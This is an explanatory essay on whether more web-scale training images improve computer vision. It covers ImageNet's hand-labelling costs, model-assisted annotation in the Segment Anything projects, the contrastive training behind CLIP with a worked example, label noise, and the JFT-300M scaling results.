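# Computer vision and web-scale training data: how far more images improve performance, and where the gains stop

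## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Computer vision aims to make programs that extract information from images, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the location of each pedestrian in a street scene. Since about 2012, most of the successful programs have been neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. People who build these networks need to know how many examples are required and whether more always help. The same questions matter to people who forecast AI, because images are easy to count. If performance depends on the number of training images, a forecaster can estimate how many images the web holds and use that to predict how good vision systems will get.

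The argument is roughly that performance rises with the number of training images, and that software can gather billions of images from the web, while people can label only so many by hand. On this argument, collections gathered automatically must overtake hand-made ones such as ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that was the field's standard through the 2010s. The claim that performance rises with the number of images is about data scaling, the usual name for adding training images and measuring what changes. It has at least three readings that are easy to confuse.

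### Three strengths of the claim

The average claim is the modest one: taken over many tasks and many models, performance goes up when researchers add images. To refute it, one would need a broad collection of tests on which the mean score stays flat, or drops, after a large increase in images. Individual failures do not touch it. Its weak spot is the word "average", since whoever picks the tests partly picks the answer. (A collection heavy in dog photographs and one heavy in tumour slides can give quite different means for the same model.)

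The reliability claim is that more images help on every task and for every model. One exception refutes it, if that exception is larger than the random variation between training runs. One candidate comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), in which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained the same network on 10 billion and on 100 billion web images. With more images, the error on a test of bird species fell from 39.1% to 36.3%, but the error on Caltech 101, a test with 101 kinds of object, rose from 6.0% to 8.9%.

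The sufficiency claim is the strongest. It holds that performance improves as images are added, even when the model, the training method and the amount of computing stay fixed. This is improvement "by data alone". A network that stops improving while a larger network trained on the same images continues to improve would be evidence against the claim. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) reported this pattern in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. One of their small networks reached the same error whatever the size of the training set, while their largest networks still improved when the set grew from one billion images to three billion.

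The forecast needs more than the average claim. A web collection may hold 300 times as many images as a hand-made one but have one label in five wrong, and we can't work out from the average claim how many extra images would make up for the wrong labels. A forecaster who extrapolates from the count of web images, with no assumptions about future chips or model sizes, is also assuming the sufficiency claim, even if the forecast doesn't mention it. If networks have to grow along with the number of images, the forecast is partly about computing power.

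### How researchers train and test a vision model

To a program, an image is a grid of numbers. A network multiplies and adds those numbers using millions or billions of adjustable weights, and in the simplest case outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. During training, if a photograph labeled "whippet" scores highest for "greyhound", the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the "whippet" score, then moves on to the next batch of images.

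Few people train a network from scratch for their own task. Most start with pretraining, a first and much larger training run on general images, and then adapt the result. Suppose a botanical garden has 2,000 labelled photographs of its orchids, far too few to train a large network. It can adapt a network already trained on hundreds of millions of web images, as Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues did for several standard tasks in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). This reuse is called transfer, and there are two common ways to do it. In fine-tuning, training continues on the orchid photographs and every weight may change. Alternatively, the garden can freeze the network, run each photograph through it, and keep the list of numbers it outputs (the features). It then trains only a linear classifier, which scores each orchid species by a weighted sum of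 the features.

A linear probe tests a pretrained network by keeping its weights fixed and training only a linear classifier on its features. A linear classifier is too simple to learn much by itself, so a good score means that pretraining had already separated the classes. Fine-tuning, which also updates the pretrained weights, is closer to what engineers do in practice, but its score reflects both the pretraining and the new labels.

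A 10-shot test is a strict test of transfer because the model gets only ten labelled examples per class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that makes 10,000 labelled images, under 1% of the training set. The largest network that Zhai and colleagues trained classified 69.52% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly after one labelled example per class, 84.86% after ten, and 90.45% after fine-tuning on the full set. Because these results differ by up to nearly 21 points with the same pretraining, a 10-shot figure for one training set and a fine-tuned figure for another do not show which set is better.

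Zero-shot classification goes further and uses no labelled examples from the test at all. The best-known method comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training pushes the list for an image towards the list for its own text and away from the lists for the other texts in the batch. This is image-text contrastive training. To classify a photograph of a dog, one then proceeds as follows:

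1. Write a sentence for each class on the test's list, such as "A photo of a boxer."
2. Run every sentence through the text network and the photograph through the image network.
3. Measure how closely the photograph's list of numbers points in the same direction as each sentence's list (the cosine similarity), and choose the closest sentence.

In 2021 CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching ResNet-50, a standard network of the time trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million training images. "Zero-shot" here means that CLIP was not trained on labelled examples from ImageNet. The term can mislead, because the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP did train on surely include plenty of dogs next to the word "dog".

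Surprisingly, zero-shot CLIP did about as well, on average over 20 datasets, as a linear classifier trained on the same features with four labelled examples per class. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence names the concept directly, while a single photograph of a dog on a lawn could be an example of either the dog or the lawn.

The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine, and ImageNet has both). Putting the names into sentences, and averaging over many different sentences, raised accuracy by almost five points across 36 datasets without changing the training images. Using four times as much computing would have given about the same gain. A comparison that doesn't hold the method constant can therefore attribute a gain to the data when a change in method caused it.

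Finding objects needs a different score from naming them. A detection system draws boxes, each with a class name and a confidence, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The usual threshold is one half, which is the overlap when the system's box is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to the left.

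Precision is the share of the system's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Suppose the test photographs contain three dogs and the system draws four "dog" boxes, of which the first, third and fourth most confident are correct. Precision at each correct box is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and in the simplest version of the calculation the average precision is the mean of the three, 0.81. If the fourth box is wrong as well, the third dog contributes zero and the average precision drops to 0.56. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over all classes, and higher is better. Many researchers also average over stricter overlap requirements, up to 95%, so a good mAP can be much lower than a good classification accuracy. In 2017 a score of 37.4 on the detection benchmark COCO was state of the art.

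An image count can refer to unique images, which are the different images in a training set, or to images seen, which are all the images shown during training, including repeats. An epoch is one pass through the whole set, so CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million image-text pairs make 12.8 billion images seen.

For a given network, the computing needed for training is proportional to the number of images processed, counting repeats. If the training set grows tenfold and the number of epochs stays the same, computing also grows tenfold, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of more computing. Wang and colleagues avoided this by stopping every run at 100 billion images seen, which meant 100 epochs for their set of one billion images, ten for ten billion, and one for 100 billion. With computing fixed, a larger dataset replaces repeated images with new ones.

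### ImageNet as a test

Most ImageNet results use a subset of a larger collection. Researchers at several American universities fixed this subset for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its 1,281,167 training images (usually given as "1.2 million"), 50,000 validation images for checking progress and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Paid online workers checked the labels. No class contains another, so the list includes 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class.

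Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the system's first choice is the right label, and top-1 error is the share for which it is wrong. On the 50,000 validation images, 76.2% means about 38,100 right and 11,900 wrong, and one percentage point is 500 photographs. The competition also allowed a measure called top-5, which accepts the right label anywhere among five guesses. CLIP's 76.2% becomes 95% on that measure, so for many of its errors the right label was among its next four guesses. Each image has only one correct label, so if a photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, top-1 counts one of two reasonable answers as an error.

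ImageNet is therefore both the hand-made training set that web collections are supposed to overtake and the test that researchers use to decide whether they have. Because ImageNet's photographs came from the web, a large enough web collection will contain some of the test images, and a network could score well on those because it was trained on them. Zhai and colleagues removed 927,000 near-duplicates of images in their benchmarks from their collection of three billion. Even within ImageNet, 890 validation images have a near-copy in the training set, though Sun and colleagues found that removing such duplicates made no significant difference to their results.

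### Where the idea came from

The idea that a large enough number of images might be sufficient for recognition is older than the current kind of neural network. In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how large a collection has to be before a program can recognise things just by looking up similar pictures. They typed some 75,000 English nouns into seven image search engines, downloaded results for eight months, and shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. After they removed duplicates under each noun, 79,302,017 images remained, each labelled with the noun that had retrieved it. This is a weak label, meaning one taken automatically from web signals and often wrong. When the team checked a sample by hand, label accuracy settled at around 44% beyond the first hundred results for a noun.

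To label a new photograph, the program shrank it to the size of the images in the collection and found the 80 most similar ones. Each counted as a vote for its own noun and for every broader category above it, so an image labeled "yellowfin tuna" was also a vote for "tuna", "fish" and "animal". Votes from correct labels accumulated in the same categories, while those from wrong labels were scattered. At detecting whether a photograph contained a person, the program performed comparably to a purpose-built face detector.

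Recognition improved as the collection grew from thousands of images to tens of millions, but each visible improvement required multiplying the size of the collection, so adding a fixed number of images helped less and less. The gains were also uneven across categories. Torralba and colleagues scored each category by how well the program ranked images with the object above images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all 79 million images, "person" scored 0.87 and "bird" only 0.70. Nearly a quarter of the images contained people, which partly explains the difference. A better method of comparing two images also raised the scores with no change in the data. The team concluded that many categories will have very few examples however large a collection grows, and that those categories need more sophisticated methods. The study that did the most to launch the idea therefore supports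 the average claim but also gives reasons to doubt the sufficiency claim.

A year later, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), an essay by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, gave the idea its slogan. The essay is mostly about language, and its main example is a collection of a trillion words from unfiltered web pages. The three researchers preferred this collection, despite its many errors, to a carefully annotated one a millionth of the size. In their experience, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". Their example from vision is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The program worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well when it had millions.

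The essay by Halevy and colleagues makes two points that people who cite it for the slogan tend to leave out. The first is that there is a threshold of sufficient data, after which a collection covers more or less everything a task requires. This predicts a jump followed by a plateau, rather than steady gains from every further billion images. The second is that large collections exist only for things people already do routinely. Translators produce millions of sentence pairs in their ordinary work, but nobody routinely produces grammatical diagrams. Similarly, people often write captions for their photographs but do not outline the objects in them. In his lecture *Opportunities of Scale*, Hays describes the method as stealing labels from the nearest neighbour, but warns that "we can't really 'brute force' computer vision". Even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10^7400 possible images.

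### Four landmark training sets

After 2012, training sets stopped growing for a while. In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) noted that networks had grown from 7 layers to 101 in five years but were still trained on the same million ImageNet images. The larger sets that followed came from Google.

| Year | Training set | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
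| 2012 | ImageNet competition set | 1.2 million | People checked one class name per image |
| 2017 | JFT-300M | 300 million | Software chose among 18,291 categories; about 20% of labels wrong |
| 2021 | JFT-3B | nearly 3 billion | A semi-automatic process, about 30,000 categories |
| 2025 | WebLI-100B | 100 billion | Descriptions and page titles from the web |

The training set in the last row is roughly 80,000 times the size of the one in the first. The table lists landmarks and leaves out some records, such as another group's pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs by 2018. Labels also changed, from checked class names to whatever text sat beside the picture, and the networks and the computing used to train them grew enormously over the same years. All of these changes help a 2025 system beat one from 2012, so measuring how much the images contributed requires comparing runs within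 a single study that use the same network and see the same number of images in training, counting repeats.

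## Why labelling images by hand cannot keep pace with the web

ImageNet is the only one of the four training sets in the table above whose labels people checked one image at a time. Its builders kept good records of how they did this and how long it took. Those records are the best way to test the forecast's claim that people cannot label images as fast as software can collect them.

### Building ImageNet

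Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) began ImageNet with a list of categories from WordNet, an English database that groups words with the same meaning and links each group to broader ones, so that "whippet" sits somewhere below "dog" and "dog" below "mammal". Because each group represents a single meaning, a river bank and a bank that holds money are separate entries. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 checked photographs for most of them.

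The team then collected pictures by sending each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results, so the team also added broader words to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had an average of over 10,000 candidates per category, but Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at around 10%. In a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the project's leader, Fei-Fei Li, reported a higher average of 26% for mammals, but accuracy varied widely, with 80% of the results for "bottlenose dolphin" correct and only 4% of those for "walrus".

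Removing the wrong pictures was the expensive step. The team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a category's definition with a batch of candidate pictures and clicked on the ones that matched. Some workers didn't read the definition, which could lead to mistakes when a word had an unfamiliar meaning. WordNet, for example, has an entry for "keyboard" that means a holder with hooks for keys. The team therefore added a quiz on the definition.

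One worker's vote is unreliable, but collecting ten votes on every image would be wasteful, so the team worked out how many votes each category needed. At least ten workers voted on each image in a small initial sample, and the team used these votes to calculate how likely an image was to belong to its category after any given pattern of answers. Two yes votes with none against meant a 97% chance for "cat" but 83% for "Burmese cat", for which three yes votes meant only 90%. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the votes reached a preset level of confidence.

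An independent group later checked images from 80 randomly chosen categories at each level of the hierarchy and found 99.7% of the labels correct, though later audits of the competition's test labels found more errors. The cleaning also improved recognition, at least with the methods of 2009. Deng and colleagues classified animals by looking up similar pictures, much as Torralba and colleagues had done, and got better results using only the images that workers had approved than using the larger set of raw search results.

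ImageNet grew quickly at first, then slowed. According to Li, it had no images in July 2008, 3 million by that December and 11 million by April 2010. In August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. In 2009 the team had expected to reach about 50 million images within two years.

### What the checking costs

Before the team found Mechanical Turk, the plan was to have students do the work. Li's estimate assumed 40,000 categories that a photograph can show, 10,000 candidates for each, three people per image, and a speed of two images a second. That makes

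40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or 19 years without a break. Li's moral was that "no graduate students would want to do this project".

In *Where have we been?* (2017), Li, who publishes as L. Fei-Fei, and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. A thousand people working around the clock would get through 19 years of clicking in a week, but somebody would still have to pay for the same number of hours.

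At 1.5 seconds per image, labelling a billion images by hand takes about 417,000 hours, or 208 working years of 2,000 hours each. Labelling a hundred billion takes about 20,800 working years.

These figures do not settle the question. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, checking a billion images would cost about 6 million dollars, which a company that can train on a billion images can afford. But this estimate is close to the minimum, because it counts the images that people check, not the ones they keep. If one search result in ten is right, a billion correct images require ten billion candidates and about 2,080 working years. The estimate also assumes a rate of two images a second, which allows only a glance at each. In practice, the project completed 11 million images in 21 months, and at that pace a billion would take about 160 years.

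A yes-or-no label records only whether an image contains one category, but a system that has to find objects also needs their positions. For ImageNet's boxes, Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, split the work among three people. One drew a box around one object, another judged whether the box was tight, and a third looked for objects that still had no box. Each box took 88 seconds of work on average, or 42 seconds using medians, which are less affected by workers who left in the middle of a task. The checkers accepted only 62% of the boxes.

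Tracing an object's outline takes even longer. For the *Microsoft COCO* detection benchmark (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), workers took over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each, before any checking. At that rate, outlining 2.5 million objects takes 55,000 hours. Workers had already spent about 20,000 hours identifying which of 91 categories appeared in each image and 10,000 hours marking every example. The total is about 85,000 hours for 328,000 images, or roughly 15 minutes per image.

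| What people provide | Human time | Working years per billion |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no on one category, from three people | 1.5 seconds per image | 208 |
| One outline, unchecked | 79 seconds per object | 11,000 |
| One box, with both checks | 88 seconds per object | 12,200 |
| Outlines of all objects from 91 categories | 15.5 minutes per image | 130,000 |

Whether hand labelling can keep up depends a great deal on the kind of label. A rich company could pay people to label a billion images with category names, but it could not pay for outlines of the objects in that many images, at least not with the tools of 2014.

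### Limits that money does not remove

Workers can check images only against a predefined list of categories, and every list leaves things out. ImageNet took its list from a dictionary, and some of the entries, such as a two-year-old horse, can't be identified from a photograph. About a fifth of the first 5,247 categories ended up with very few images, either for this reason or because the web contained few. Lin and colleagues drew their candidates partly from what children aged four to eight could name around them, then dropped categories for which they couldn't easily collect 5,000 examples. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it excludes rare things by design.

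Labelling takes more work as the list of categories grows. For the ImageNet detection contest, the organisers had to know which of 200 kinds of object were in each of 400,000 images, a total of 80 million yes-or-no questions. They avoided many of these by asking general questions first, since a picture without animals needs no question about cats. Without that shortcut, checking a billion images for all 21,841 ImageNet categories would take about 22 trillion questions.

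Careful people also disagree about how to label some images. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) often met this problem at Meta while building *SAM 3*, a system that outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase. A "mouse" may be an animal or a device, people differ on what counts as "large", and a mirror may or may not include its frame. They had three experts label each test item and accepted more than one reading as correct. More experts would have measured the disagreement more precisely but would not have settled it.

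Expert knowledge is a less strict limit, since money can buy some of it, but few people in a crowd of 49,000 can reliably tell apart similar species, aircraft types or tumours. Fei-Fei and Deng cite a test in which a person sorting ImageNet's test photographs missed the right label 5.1% of the time, even with five guesses. Some errors came from fine distinctions between similar classes, and others from not knowing that a class was on the list. When Carion and colleagues asked annotators about specific foods and drinks, the annotators took 71 seconds on average to confirm by hand that an item was not in the picture, because they had to look up what it was, whereas Li's estimate allowed half a second.

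### Public sets since 2012

Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, found that new public labelled sets had stayed roughly the same size since 2012. The largest they listed were Open Images (9 million images), a set from Tencent (17.5 million), YFCC-100M (99 million) and PlaNet (126 million). The last two hardly count as hand-labelled, because they rely on information that users and cameras attached to the photographs. Without them, the largest public sets in 2021 were about the size of ImageNet in 2014.

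Companies label more data in private, but they also have to limit what they label. Emam and colleagues describe how Tesla's cars send back images and short videos from the road for people to annotate. Labelling everything would cost too much, so software first picks the scenes the driving system is likely to learn most from.

The pattern has continued since the survey. Meta released the largest public sets of outlines in 2023 and 2025, with 11 million and 5.2 million images. But the number of labels on each image has grown sharply, and people did not draw most of them.

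### When models propose and people check

A model can propose labels for people to correct, and the corrected labels can train a better model. Even before the current generation of systems, *Lean Crowdsourcing* (Branson, Van Horn and Perona, 2017) combined workers' votes with a vision model that learned as the votes came in. This cut the time for filtering web search results by a factor of 4 to 11, and the time for drawing boxes around pedestrians by a factor of 2 to 4. With the savings from filtering, the estimate above for a billion images would fall from 208 working years to between 19 and 52.

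Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, took this much further with outlines, which they call masks. They worked in three stages:

1. Annotators clicked on an object, the model drew the mask, and the annotators fixed it with a brush and an eraser. As the team retrained the model, the time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. This stage gave 4.3 million masks.
2. The model filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added what it had missed. The leftovers were harder, so the time went back up to 34 seconds. People added another 5.9 million masks.
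3. The model worked alone. The team placed a grid of 1,024 points on each image, had the model propose masks at every point, and kept those that were confident, stable and not duplicates.

Segment Anything produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, 99.1% of them without human help. Multiplying the number of remaining masks by the time spent on each gives roughly 72,000 to 96,000 hours of human work. COCO took about as long and produced 1/440 as many masks.

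The masks are good, though the evidence slightly overstates their quality. Professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 random images, and 94% of the masks overlapped with their corrected version by more than 90%. Outlines of the same object by two people typically overlap by 85% to 91%. But these annotators started from the model's masks, and people correcting a decent outline tend to leave most of it alone. A bigger limitation is that the annotators never recorded what the objects were, so the project reduced the work of outlining objects but added nothing to the list of categories.

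Labelling video sped up even more at first. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that, in a controlled comparison, this successor to SAM cut the time to outline an object in one frame from 37.8 seconds to 4.5. For ten seconds of video at six frames a second, that reduces the work per object from about 38 minutes to four and a half.

SAM 3, from November 2025, added names back to the masks. One model proposes phrases for an image, and another outlines everything that seems to match. The masks are then checked for quality and for whether they cover every example of the phrase. People did both checks for the first 4.3 million pairs of image and phrase. The team then used their answers to train a language model to do the checks, and people mostly corrected the pairs that failed. About 97% of the 146 million pairs that Carion and colleagues list for the image stages came after this change. The human-assisted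 set has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. A further 1.4 billion masks had no human involvement.

Carion and colleagues timed the labelling of the same food and drink image-phrase pairs under different arrangements. A person starting from only the phrase needed 90 seconds per pair. Human time fell to 50 seconds when people did all the checks on a model's proposals, and to 23 when models did the checks. Between the first and last arrangements, it fell from 71 seconds to 6 for the 88.5% of pairs where the phrase describes something that isn't in the picture, but only from 236 to 152 for the rest. Most of the remaining labour is in drawing and fixing masks, and at 23 seconds each, a billion pairs would still take around 3,200 working years.

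Starting from a model's suggestions doesn't always save annotators time. On SAM 3's videos, annotators who did so were 40% slower than those who started from scratch, although they found 9% more objects.

Emam and colleagues argued in 2021 that human annotation would stay indispensable. All of them list an affiliation with Scale AI, which sells data labelling, and that is a reason to examine their argument closely but not to dismiss it. They argue mostly from the need for labelled images of the target task. For instance, when networks were trained to draw boxes around objects in COCO images, one trained from scratch for long enough caught up with one pretrained on ImageNet's class names. Pretraining gave a significant advantage only with less than about a tenth of COCO's images. Adding computer-generated street scenes to a third of the real labelled images beat using all the real images alone,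 but without any real images the score was more than 20 points lower.

Even if this is right, hand-labelled sets still cannot match web data in size. Emam and colleagues themselves advise spending money on labels for the task at hand before cleaning up the labels used for pretraining. Under this approach, the billions of pretraining images come from the web, and people do the smaller but more important job of labelling images for the task, along with other work such as supplying the examples that guide automatic selection.

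SAM 3 tests more directly whether people are needed for a new subject. Carion and colleagues trained a model on their human-assisted data with food and drink left out, then trained it further on food images with labels of differing quality. Unfiltered labels from the model helped only somewhat. Labels that the checking models had filtered started slightly behind labels that people had checked and corrected, but caught up as the number of images grew. Without the earlier human-assisted data in the training mix, every version did worse, and the human-checked labels pulled ahead again.

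According to Fei-Fei and Deng, the ImageNet team considered letting algorithms help with the labelling but decided against it, because a machine-made dataset could "only match the best algorithms of the time". In the food experiment, however, the model trained on filtered machine labels ended up better than the system that had produced them. This result comes from one team working in one domain, and the model also relied on human-assisted data. SAM 3 scored 54 out of 100 on its team's main test, while people scored 73, so people can still correct a good deal of its output.

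## Learning from labels the web supplies

Software can download a billion photographs faster than people can check them, but most pictures on the web already come with some kind of label. A photographer adds a hashtag, a shop writes a description, or someone types "tortoise" into a search engine and clicks on a picture. These labels are nearly free but often wrong. The forecast that web collections must overtake hand-made ones depends on how much a network can learn from such labels.

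### Where the labels come from

Google built JFT-300M from the data behind its image search. An algorithm used signals from web pages, links between pages and user feedback to produce over a billion image-label pairs, then kept the 375 million it could assign most precisely. The 300 million images have 1.26 labels each on average. The 18,291 categories include 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle. About one label in five is wrong, and Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels are missing, because nobody had listed everything in the pictures. They filled some gaps with a hierarchy of categories, so a photograph labelled "apple" also counted as "fruit".

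Instagram users label their own photographs with hashtags. For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook chose up to 17,000 hashtags that match nouns in WordNet and downloaded public images that had at least one of them. They merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and did almost no other cleaning. Images in a set of one billion had about two of the chosen hashtags each, on average.

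Training on the text beside an image doesn't require researchers to fix a list of categories beforehand, as training on search signals or hashtags does. Radford and colleagues built CLIP's training set from image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, such as common words and article titles from the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, filtered much less. They collected 1.8 billion images with their alt text, the description a web page stores for readers who can't see the picture, and mainly dropped texts that were very short, very long or shared by more than ten images. The remaining texts ranged from "motorcycle front wheel" to "file london barge race 2 jpg". Their model, ALIGN, still reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet,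 against 76.2% for CLIP.

### The contrastive loss, with a batch of three

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. This is hard because many different texts could plausibly accompany the same image. The network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained, in any order. Matching whole texts with images, instead of predicting words, made training about four times more efficient again.

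For the matching task, take a batch of N image-text pairs. The image network turns image i into a list of numbers xᵢ, and the text network turns text j into a list yⱼ. The program scales every list to length one, so the product xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine similarity of the image and the text. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L(image to text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

L(text to image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/σ) ]

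The fraction in the upper line is the probability that the model gives to image i's own text among all the texts in the batch. The fraction in the lower line is the probability that it gives to a text's own image among all the images. The temperature σ, which the network learns during training, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, the similarities are as follows, and σ is 0.1:

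| | "our dog in the garden" | "crane by the river" | "blue teapot for sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the crane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the teapot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

1. For the dog photograph, dividing by σ gives 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the right text gets a probability of 148.4 ÷ 171.2, or 0.87. The loss for this row is −log 0.87, which is 0.14.
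2. The crane photograph gives its own text a probability of 0.84, for a loss of 0.17.
3. The teapot photograph is as similar to the crane's text as to its own, so the probability is only 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. The average over the three rows is 0.357.
4. Down the columns, the right photographs get probabilities of 0.94, 0.58 and 0.79, and the average loss is 0.286. The total is 0.643. A model that guessed at random would have a total of 2 log 3, or about 2.2.

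Training reduces the total by moving the lists. In the image-to-text half, the teapot photograph's list moves towards its own text's list with a strength of 0.53 (one minus 0.47), away from the crane's with a strength of 0.47, and away from the dog's with a strength of 0.06. Most of the push away is therefore from the crane's text, which the model had confused with the teapot's.

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick each image's text out from 32,767 wrong ones. Jia and colleagues found that using only a quarter of the wrong pairs in each batch cut a measure of ImageNet accuracy from 64.6% to 63.3%. The method also creates label noise, because a batch that large contains many photos of dogs, and for each one the loss treats the captions of all the others as wrong.

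### Why wrong labels can still teach

Training averages the corrections from a whole batch of images before changing any weights, so wrong labels mostly cancel out if they are spread over many classes. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and 80% of its dog photographs are labelled "dog" while the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Each wrong label then appears on about 2% of the dog photographs, and the network ends up less confident but still gives "dog" the highest score. The right label doesn't need a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong one.

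In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, adding 100 images with random labels for each correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10 expected by chance, yet the network classified over 90% of the test digits correctly. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, a small network reached 70% top-5 accuracy.

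This tolerance requires more images. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits with ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 images in all. With fifty random labels per correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 images. For the same number of images, clean labels always gave better results.

Labelling errors that all point the same way do not cancel out. JFT's algorithm sometimes confuses "tortoise" with "tortoise-shell glasses". If most photographs of such glasses are labelled "tortoise", a network trained on them will learn that the glasses are tortoises, and ten times as many images labelled by the same algorithm will only reinforce the error. Rolnick and colleagues also tested skewed errors and found that accuracy barely suffered until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. A systematic error therefore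 does limited harm while it affects a minority of the images of a thing, but serious harm once it affects about half. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes another such error, in which captions that repeat words visible in the picture teach the network to read the words instead of recognising what the picture shows.

Web labels contain a mixture of errors, and at least one test found these less harmful than random errors. For *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2020), Yilmaz and Heckel searched Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes and downloaded 1.45 million images. Only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class. A standard network trained on these images had an error of 10.56%, compared with 15% when trained on ImageNet's 130,000 images of those classes. The researchers had to stop training early because networks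 fit correct labels before wrong ones. They also chose classes whose names do not overlap, and the method failed on classes whose names did.

This result is less surprising given the size of the Flickr set. At 10% to 50% correct, it contained between 145,000 and 725,000 correctly labelled images, more than ImageNet had. Many of the wrongly labelled images probably belonged to no class on the list. In a similar collection that Yilmaz and Heckel made, one image labelled "dog" was a screenshot. Rolnick and colleagues had found that wrongly labelled images from outside the list of classes did about half as much damage as wrongly labelled images from inside it.

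For image-text pairs, Jia and colleagues measured roughly how many noisy examples replace a clean one. They compared three million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a heavily filtered web collection, with random samples of their own lightly filtered data:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy by nearest match | Right image found for a caption, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, heavily filtered | 48.7% | 15.5% |
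| 3 million, lightly filtered | 41.3% | 6.3% |
| 6 million, lightly filtered | 47.9% | 11.9% |
| 12 million, lightly filtered | 51.4% | 17.5% |

Matching the clean pairs took two to four times as many noisy ones. The full noisy set has 600 times as many pairs as the clean set, so its size seems to more than make up for the noise here. But the comparison used a single, relatively small network, and the cleaner pairs also came from the web, so the ratio is weak evidence about labels that people have checked.

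### Sun and colleagues: 300 million images

A 2017 experiment at Google did the most to persuade vision researchers. Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a standard network with 101 layers, on JFT-300M for four epochs, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned it on several tasks and compared it with the same network pretrained on ImageNet. They also tried starting the JFT-300M training from the ImageNet model instead of from random weights.

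| Test | ImageNet | JFT-300M | JFT-300M, started from the ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, COCO (mAP) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects, Pascal VOC (mAP, overlap of one half) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects, Pascal VOC (mean overlap) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating body joints, COCO (average precision) | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. Web labels gave better results on every task, but the gains were modest for a dataset with over 200 times as many images as ImageNet. Starting from the ImageNet model helped on two of the tasks in the table and made almost no difference on the other two.

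The team also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images to see how the gain depended on quantity. Detection scores rose logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same number of points. On a separate set of 8,000 COCO images used for such comparisons, a model pretrained on 30 million images scored 31.9 and one pretrained on all 300 million scored 36.8, a gain of about five points.

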